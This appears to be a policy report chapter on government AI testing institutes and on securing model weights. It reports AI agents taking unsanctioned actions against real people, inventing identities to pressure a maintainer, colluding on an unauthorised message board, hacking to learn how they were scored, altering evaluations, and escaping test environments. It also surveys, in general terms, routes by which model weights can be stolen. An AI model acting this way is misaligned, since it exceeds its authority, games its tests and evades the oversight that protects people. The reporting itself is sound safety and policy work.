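Comparisons over time are often the most useful result. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them.

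The fourth step can go badly wrong. In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the agents had caused real harm.

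AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing the behaviour, but it had begun three days earlier. Staff learned of it from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved. In separate work, AISI had models search its own live systems, and they found critical flaws that were previously unknown. A poorly equipped state tester can therefore cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

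### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up AISI inside its science and technology department in November 2023. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing equipment worth more than £1.5 billion.

AISI attracts technical staff partly by working around civil service pay. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance", which nearly doubles a specialist's pay. People of any nationality may be eligible, but the post requires a security clearance that normally takes five years' residence in the UK, which must exclude many foreign specialists.

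Even with the allowance, AISI pays less than industry, but it can offer things that a company can't, such as early access to several rival companies' models and direct influence on government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider its recruitment a success.

AISI also has a short route to decision-makers. Its Vice-Chair, Jade Leung, advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November 2026, AISI's directors wrote an open *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

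AISI's main weakness is that it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its access to unreleased models has been under threat. A law could give it that power, but companies that now show AISI how they develop their models might then share only what the law required. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

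### What the December 2026 result established

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) illustrates what a government tester can find out. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

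*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI then tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
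|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides using existing hacking tools, the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

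GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is strong evidence about this particular network. If its true success rate there were 78 per cent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. The result is weaker evidence about real companies, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A well-staffed company might notice the intruder during a 15-hour attack.

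The finding still gave the public evidence from outside OpenAI to support the company's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its own scale. But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it later that month, and AISI published the result on 1 December. AISI had no power under British law to delay the release.

A test can also become obsolete once models pass it reliably. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote of the Zero Energy range that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Two models now break in every time, so AISI can use the range to show that a newer model is faster or cheaper, but not that it can do anything harder. AISI has to keep building new ranges, so this kind of capacity needs steady funding.

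### The European AI Office

The European Union has more legal power than Britain but more trouble hiring. The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If they don't show whether the developer complies with the rules, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request the source code and access to the model through a software interface or other technical means. The Commission can fine developers that refuse these requests.

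Britain has no such powers over AISI's partners. But the EU is limited in whom it can hire. Its staff rules normally require citizenship of a member country, which excludes most British and American specialists. Pay follows a fixed scale, and many contract posts last no more than six years. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at about 125, including lawyers and people who promote AI research. CFG's proposal for near-industry salaries and faster recruitment was aimed at limits like these.

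Outside experts can fill some of the gap, though the Commission still needs staff who can choose those experts and spot a bad evaluation. Its legal powers are useful even before those staff arrive, because developers have to answer its questions. But demanding access to a model achieves little if nobody at the Commission has the time or skill to test it.

### CAISSI in the United States

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department.

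CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for compute.

The leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director.

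In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking why.

The White House has also taken a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November, two former officials said that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

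| | UK AI Security Institute | European AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | About 125 staff of all kinds in 2025, within the Commission's budget | $10 million a year, no permanent director |
| Access to models | Companies agree to it | The Commission can demand it | Companies agree to it |
| Power to restrict a model | None | Yes, through the Commission | None |
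| Route to decision-makers | Direct line to the Prime Minister's office | Part of the body that decides | Informal reporting to the White House |

Britain, the EU and the United States each lack part of what government expertise on frontier AI requires. Britain could improve most by securing a legal right to access frontier models, and the EU by hiring more testers. CAISI, the US center, lacks both money and legal power. The White House has strengthened its route to decision-makers, but in a way that may make it less independent.

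### Executive Order 14409

Much of the American government's testing now falls under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order asks a small group of national security agencies to build classified tests of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part are asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model early so they can prepare.

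The White House completed the testing framework by its deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Companies don't have to take part. Thirty days is plenty of time to run an existing test, since AISI spent only four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra. But it is far too short to build a new test like Zero Energy, so the order will work only if the agencies prepare their tests well in advance. The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never reach the threshold.

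The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to how the order assigns responsibility. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, both sets the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The order also sets no public criteria for trusted partners, so a company can't tell whether it qualifies or why a competitor did.

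The Federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the Federation doesn't ask the government to publish the tests. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners.

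Having research centres assess models separately from the NSA would probably catch more technical errors. If the NSA missed 20 per cent of dangerous models and a research centre independently missed 20 per cent, both would miss 4 per cent. A second assessment would protect less against political pressure, because the research centres rely on government contracts and the agencies could overrule them in secret. That pressure is easier to resist if someone outside the executive branch, such as a congressional committee, also sees the centres' findings.

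### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is twice the centre's current budget but about a quarter of AISI's.

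Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap could be the more serious limit, since extra money is of little use if the centre can't hire people with it.

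Three later proposals, none of which is law, deal with legal power: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

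A regulator that had to approve every advanced model would need far more testers than CAISI can afford. If Congress granted that power without providing the staff, the regulator would have to choose between delaying safe models and approving dangerous ones.

### Capture by the companies

An agency can end up serving the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture. Government AI testers are especially vulnerable to capture because both their expertise and the models they test come from the AI industry. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is about three times AISI's annual budget, although "resources"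 may not mean cash.

A small centre may also depend on contractors and partners. CAISSI developed a chemistry test called DualChem with Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations for governments and businesses. The test has 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have harmful uses. The partnership looks useful so far, because the government chose the subject and the result reflects poorly on the developers. But Scale is keen to build similar tests in other fields, and a centre that gets all its tests from outside may lose the ability to judge their quality.

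The reply is that a government without its own experts depends on the industry even more. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News notes that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor them. Without its own testers, the administration would have to rely on what the companies reported about themselves.

Governments can also reduce the risk. A legal right to access would take away the companies' main source of leverage, and higher pay would make a later job at a laboratory less tempting. AISI's openness about its own failed test is mildly reassuring, especially as most of the unsanctioned actions came from a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies AISI relies on. A finding that a company strongly disputed would be a better test of AISI's independence. Zero Energy did not provide that test, because the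 result agreed with OpenAI's own rating.

### Muted or politicised findings

Capture by politicians may be the more immediate danger in the United States. Critics of CAISSI's new reporting arrangement worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders would have trouble noticing. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

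Both could be right, because the change improves one part of capacity and weakens another. How much that matters depends on the plan. A government leading a coalition can act on a secret finding as long as it is honest. Under a balance of power, foreign governments have no reason to believe a result they can't examine, particularly one from an office that answers to a rival's president.

Some secrecy is sensible because, unlike the car crash test results that the government publishes, a full account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. For Zero Energy, AISI published the success rates, costs and main limitations of the test. As a compromise, Congress could require CAISSI to publish the same kinds of information about every major model but let it withhold the methods.

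Having testers in several countries also helps. While CAISI was publishing nothing, Britain's AISI told the public what an American company's models could do. This protection is fragile, because AISI needs American companies' goodwill and Washington could pressure those companies. The objection is a reason not to measure success by the number of experts, but it isn't a reason to avoid hiring them. A hundred testers whose findings must stay secret could leave the public worse informed than twenty who report openly, and could make people think that somebody was keeping watch.

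### Expertise that serves a race

The skills that help a government detect a dangerous AI ability can also help it use that ability. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that America is in a race for super intelligence and that "we intend to win it". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the force in October 2026 after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can get early access to the models that are best at hacking. The NSA decides which models those are, and it also spies on foreign governments.

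Supporters of a halt have good reason to worry about better AI expertise inside government, because it might persuade officials that AI is worth racing for, or help them race faster. It could also concentrate power if a president's office learned what a new model could do weeks before anyone else and had experts ready to use the model against political opponents.

One reply is that ignorance doesn't stop governments from racing, and a government that has already decided to race is more dangerous if nobody can tell it that a model is misaligned. But the warning only helps if officials listen. A better reply is to make the goal more specific. A civilian institute that tests models, publishes its main findings and answers to both the legislature and the executive is useful under all three plans. A secret unit inside an intelligence agency is useful mainly to a coalition that wants to stay ahead,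 and could do harm under a halt. A funder or legislator who wants a robust goal should support the civilian institute and not assume that a secret unit will have the same effects.

The work of civilian AI institutes and intelligence agencies can overlap. AISI consults the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and AISI's former interim director had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Some cooperation is hard to avoid, because intelligence agencies know most about how states attack networks. Public findings and outside oversight at least make it easier to see whether a civilian institute is drifting towards intelligence work.

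### Harmless but not decisive

AISI's record gives some support to the strategists who, as Muehlhauser reported, think a better-informed government would make little difference. The institute has never had the power to stop a release, and its directors have to persuade ministers and companies to act on its findings. But it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so developers had a chance to fix them.

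The value of detecting a danger depends on the chance that somebody will act on the warning. Suppose better testing raises the chance of detecting a dangerous model from 30 to 80 per cent. This raises the chance of a government response by 2.5 percentage points if the government acts on 5 per cent of warnings, and by 30 points if it acts on 60 per cent. Somebody who expects governments to ignore warnings can therefore see little reason to fund testing, even if they agree that it is harmless.

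Testing may make government action more likely, since a minister has more reason to act on a demonstration than on a theoretical argument. Laws that give governments power over frontier models also can't work without people who can tell which models are dangerous. Because such laws depend on this expertise, judging it only by what it achieves on its own understates its value.

The objection is stronger when experts are scarce, because AISI's technical staff could instead be protecting model weights or working on alignment. If very powerful AI is two years away and ministers have no intention of using the testers' findings, some of them should probably move to that work. They have a much stronger reason to stay if the government is about to gain the power to act on their findings.

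## Protecting model weights and data centres from theft and sabotage

Governments can test what a model is able to do and set rules for it, but those rules bind only the company that built it. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model's abilities without having to follow the rules. Many strategists therefore treat security as a precondition for almost everything else. They argue that if outsiders can take the weights, efforts to keep a lead over rivals, halt development or enforce safety rules will all fail.

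### The precondition argument

A lead in AI is measured by the time a rival would need to catch up. If a coalition is 12 months ahead and a rival steals its newest model, the rival has an equally good one as soon as it finds enough chips to run it. The risk of theft also builds over time. If thieves have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, the chance of avoiding theft for three years is only about 34 per cent (0.7³). Cutting the yearly risk to 10 per cent raises that to about 73 per cent. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* applies this argument to the United States and cites estimates that China is only seven to ten months behind.

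During a halt in AI development, a thief could take the lead by continuing to improve a stolen model on hidden computers while everyone else had stopped.

Theft also defeats a developer's safety rules. A developer can block questions about biological weapons and ban users who keep asking, but someone who steals the weights can remove the filters and run the model without an account. RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that, besides the weights, a thief needs little more than the model's basic design and the computing power to run it. At the time, running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had already leaked irreversibly.

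The argument is strongest for models that a company has built but not released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A thief who took such a model would have abilities that no customer could buy. Theft matters much less for an older model that open-weight releases have overtaken. RAND leaves open-weight models out of its framework because there is no point in guarding a copy of a model that anyone can download.

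An attacker might also want to do damage rather than steal, for example by disabling a data centre, ruining a training run or altering the weights so that the model secretly serves somebody else. An altered model could harm everyone who relies on it. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June policy framework that malicious changes to weights should count as a critical safety incident, just as theft would. RAND's framework covers only theft, so a company could score well on it without doing everything needed to prevent sabotage.

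### Attackers and their routes in

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. It then defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states carrying out their top-priority operations, and a corresponding security level for each.

It also found 38 ways attackers could reach the weights, in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer crime: running unauthorised software, using stolen logins, breaking the system that checks logins, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. A fifth exploits features of AI systems. The other four usually take more effort: eavesdropping or reaching networks that have no internet connection, getting into the building, tampering with something a supplier provides, and bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee.

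A defender has to cover all nine, because strong protection against one does not make up for a gap in another. Eight of the 38 routes are probably feasible for states but not for criminals, so a company that plans only for criminals may leave those eight unguarded.

The experts rated how likely a single operation using each route was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. Repeated attempts are much more dangerous, since if each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 88 per cent. RAND warns that its ratings may be too low, because the most advanced attackers often go unnoticed for years. National security experts told RAND that most of the major state operations they knew about had never become public.

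### What each security level requires

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main requirements | Independent layers of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Access controls, activity logs, two-step logins, regular software updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
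| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, a programme against insider threats, elite teams that test the defences | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

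Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Extra layers help because an attacker has to get through all of them. If the chance of getting through any one layer is 50 per cent, two layers let through 25 per cent of attacks, four let through about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. But these figures hold only if the layers are independent, because an administrator who controlled all eight could let an attacker through every one.

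RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as likely to stop the attackers each level is designed for, but says only that one could plausibly claim this of SL5, the top level. In 2024 it thought that no company could yet reach SL5.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, such a state could still steal the weights of a company that had paid for SL5.

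The attackers have also changed since 2024. AISI's Zero Energy test showed how cheaply a model can now break into a well-protected simulated network. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A criminal gang with such tools may be able to do what RAND expected only from states, so the measures RAND listed for SL3 may no longer stop every attacker SL3 is meant to stop. Defenders can use AI too, but they have to find and fix their weaknesses before an attacker finds one.

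### The main defences and their price

The simplest defence is to give fewer people and machines access to the weights. Few of the employees who use a model need to copy its files, so a company can keep the files on a small number of closely monitored machines and give most employees an interface that returns only the model's answers. Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a deep cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

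Limiting the rate at which data can leave a data centre slows theft because model weights are so large. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. But a model with millions of customers has to send out far more than one megabyte a second. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether a limit could be tight enough to prevent theft without badly disrupting normal work.

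A company can encrypt model weights on a disk, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before using them, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing makes the weights readable only inside a protected part of the hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology wasn't ready for full-scale use in mid-2024.

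At SL5, weights that aren't serving customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Staff there are supervised, and strict rules prevent even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Engineers can't plug in a laptop to fix an urgent fault, so some faults will last longer. Weights that serve customers over the internet are harder to protect. For these, RAND recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and output only the model's answers.

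RAND didn't estimate the cost of SL4 or SL5, but it thought companies could take most of its urgent steps within about a year, and that protection from the strongest states might take about five. Even a company that started in 2024 might therefore not have that protection until 2029. SL4 may also require changes to how companies set up data centres, which are easier to make before construction.

The effect on research speed is harder to estimate, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow work most. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of what even a more modest effort involves. Starting in April 2026, the company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security,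 reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

If each of those engineers cost $500,000 a year, three months of their time would cost about $19 million, which a company of Anthropic's size can easily afford. The delayed research and products probably cost it more. This also helps explain why protecting weights scored low on tractability in O'Brien and colleagues' survey.

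### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined security at the two companies, told the *Financial Times* that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

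Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because outsiders can't see many of the measures that SL3 requires. It is a weaker answer to the main finding, because Anthropic had itself said in its August risk report that its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer was secure enough against them.

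In a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI as *Security*, Lisa Thiergart similarly estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

Even SL4 might not be enough. On the day of the *Financial Times* report, *The New York Times* reported that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool to breach sensitive networks at the CIA and FBI. If the officials are right, the hackers got past agencies with decades of experience keeping out foreign spies, and an AI company at SL3 should not expect to do better.

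RAND's SL3 is easy to confuse with ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI safety levels. SL3 should stop disgruntled employees as well as criminals. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with security measures meant for non-state threats. That same month, it narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. A company can therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3", although its models are now far more capable.

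The companies have made their own commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. According to an unofficial summary, *responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic thinks it may be unable to meet the higher security levels alone, because RAND expects that defending against leading states will require help from national security agencies. This is realistic, but a commitment that depends on governments and competitors is weaker than a promise to stop training until the weights are secure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties safeguards to what a model can do. When RAND looked at such policies in 2024, they did not yet contain concrete security plans.

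Both companies are also hiring from US intelligence agencies, and OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). This fits RAND's advice that SL4 requires a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies.

Other groups are working on the top level. The SL5 Task Force wants to turn it into a standard that companies can adopt, and the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration* in the newsletter multipliercg. A standard could help before any company meets it, because suppliers of chips and buildings need to know what to make. The newsletter also reports that the laboratories' security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development, so a standard that slows it may need government backing.

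### The case for federal action

Companies have an economic incentive to spend too little on security. If terrorists steal a model, the developer loses some revenue, but the public suffers most of the harm. A company that considers only its own losses will buy enough security to protect its business, but too little to protect the public.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) urged the US government to work with companies on stronger requirements for AI laboratories and data centres. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published on the legal site Just Security, proposes that Washington treat laboratory security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that companies could do much more and that the government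 should require them to. Rosen wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

Security requirements would work best combined with government help. No company could comply with a law demanding SL5 by next year, but a government can offer things that a company can't easily buy, such as classified intelligence about who is planning an attack. Feldman and colleagues are right that this makes security partly a public responsibility, though government help also gives officials more influence over the companies.

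### Threats that start inside

RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a serious risk, and by 2026 those insiders included AI agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR studied OpenAI's July 2026 breach and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

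On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers by building on other agents' work, according to a company account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). They changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. The account mentions no attempt to take weights, but the agents had got from a test environment to the company's research machines, and a thief might need to make the same move. Defences against intruders from the internet would not have stopped the agents, because they were already inside.

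Anthropic now lists its own models breaking out of its systems as a threat, alongside theft and attacks from outside. It uses so many AI agents that controls designed for human employees no longer suit them. After its models gained access to outside computers during tests, Anthropic found that it had relied mostly on one defence, the set-up of the test environment. It has since added a program that watches for escape attempts, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

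Insiders can also misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the flaw gave access to Mythos Preview without filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights.

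Many defences against spies also work against AI agents. Blocking outgoing traffic makes it harder for a Chinese intelligence officer, an employee or the model itself to copy the weights. Security therefore matters even to people who worry much more about misaligned AI than about China. These defences may not hold for long against a model that is very good at hacking, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves to outside computers.

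### How much security buys

A rival can acquire much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that Chinese companies were systematically using distillation on American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The next month the security company Xint described a flaw at OpenAI that had let researchers move records of a model's reasoning from one model to another. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) explains that this could have made distillation cheaper.

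Securing the weights does little to prevent distillation, in which a rival queries the model as a customer would and trains a new model on its answers. RAND lists distillation among its 38 attack routes, and SL3 limits the number of queries per account, but a determined rival can open more accounts. Distillation usually produces an imperfect copy, and a rival can't distil a model it has no way to query. A thief gets an exact copy at once, without having to train a new model, and may be able to take an unreleased model.

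Research ideas are even harder to protect than weights. RAND focused on weights partly because a model's design is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's leaders seem to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring American technology. They also buy data from commercial sellers and intercept it as it crosses the world's networks. If weights become harder to steal, some of that effort will probably move elsewhere.

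A rival may not need to steal a model if it can wait for open-weight models to catch up. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Open-weight models are further behind the systems that companies have built but not released.

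Security is much less valuable to a coalition that wants to stay ahead when its lead is small. Suppose better security cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30 to 5 per cent. If the coalition is 12 months ahead and a theft would reduce its lead to three months, better security saves an average of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 months of lead a year. This is a net gain unless the security slows the coalition's research by more than about 19 per cent (2.25 months out of every 12). If the coalition is only three months ahead and a theft would wipe out its lead, better security saves an average of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 months a year, and a slowdown of more than about 6 per cent would lose more of the lead than the security saved.

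Distillation may be part of why the gap is so small, so a company that prevented it would give others more reason to steal its weights. This is a reason to work on distillation and theft together.

The calculation also leaves out some of the main benefits of security. A terrorist might do much more harm with today's best model than with one from six months ago, particularly if developers have just found a dangerous new ability and have not yet prepared for it. A few months could also become more important, because if AI made research four times as fast, three months would bring as much progress as a year does now. Supporters of a halt would not consider slower research a drawback.

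### Secrecy, cost and concentrated power

Companies can use security to hide information other than their weights. SL4 involves prioritising leak prevention over other goals and restricting details of how the company protects its weights. Managers could extend such rules to embarrassing test results, and employees who saw something dangerous would find it harder to collect evidence. Governments may prefer secrecy too. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

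Outside testers can check a company's conduct through an interface that lets them question a model and read records of what it did without releasing its weights. The Jerusalem Post reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems. But an isolated network makes outside testing slower, and a company can use it as an excuse to refuse testing. A law that requires stronger security should therefore also guarantee access for testers and protect whistleblowers.

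Strict security also favours large companies. A programme that costs $500 million a year would take 1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 25 per cent at one that earns $2 billion. Regulators can reduce this problem by tying requirements to what a model can do, so that small companies pay only if they build something dangerous. Governments could also support secure data centres of the kind CFG proposes and let smaller developers rent space in them.

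The danger of a power grab is harder to deal with. If only 20 people can use the world's most capable model, anyone who wants to misuse it needs at most 20 people to cooperate. RAND's measures help a little, because SL3 calls for several people to approve sensitive actions and for the company to monitor them. But the company's leaders control both the approvals and the monitoring, so somebody outside the company would have to check the records.

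These measures would be even less effective against the company's own government. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker and warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence agencies target domestic organisations. Reaching SL5 will probably require help from intelligence agencies, which would bring those agencies closer to the weights.

People who favour a balance among many actors may have further doubts, since better security at American companies helps to preserve an American lead. Some also want developers to release their weights. But Plan A would keep weights secret, so its supporters could back strong protection for weights and still oppose secrecy about how companies train and test their models.

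### Deterrence by sabotage

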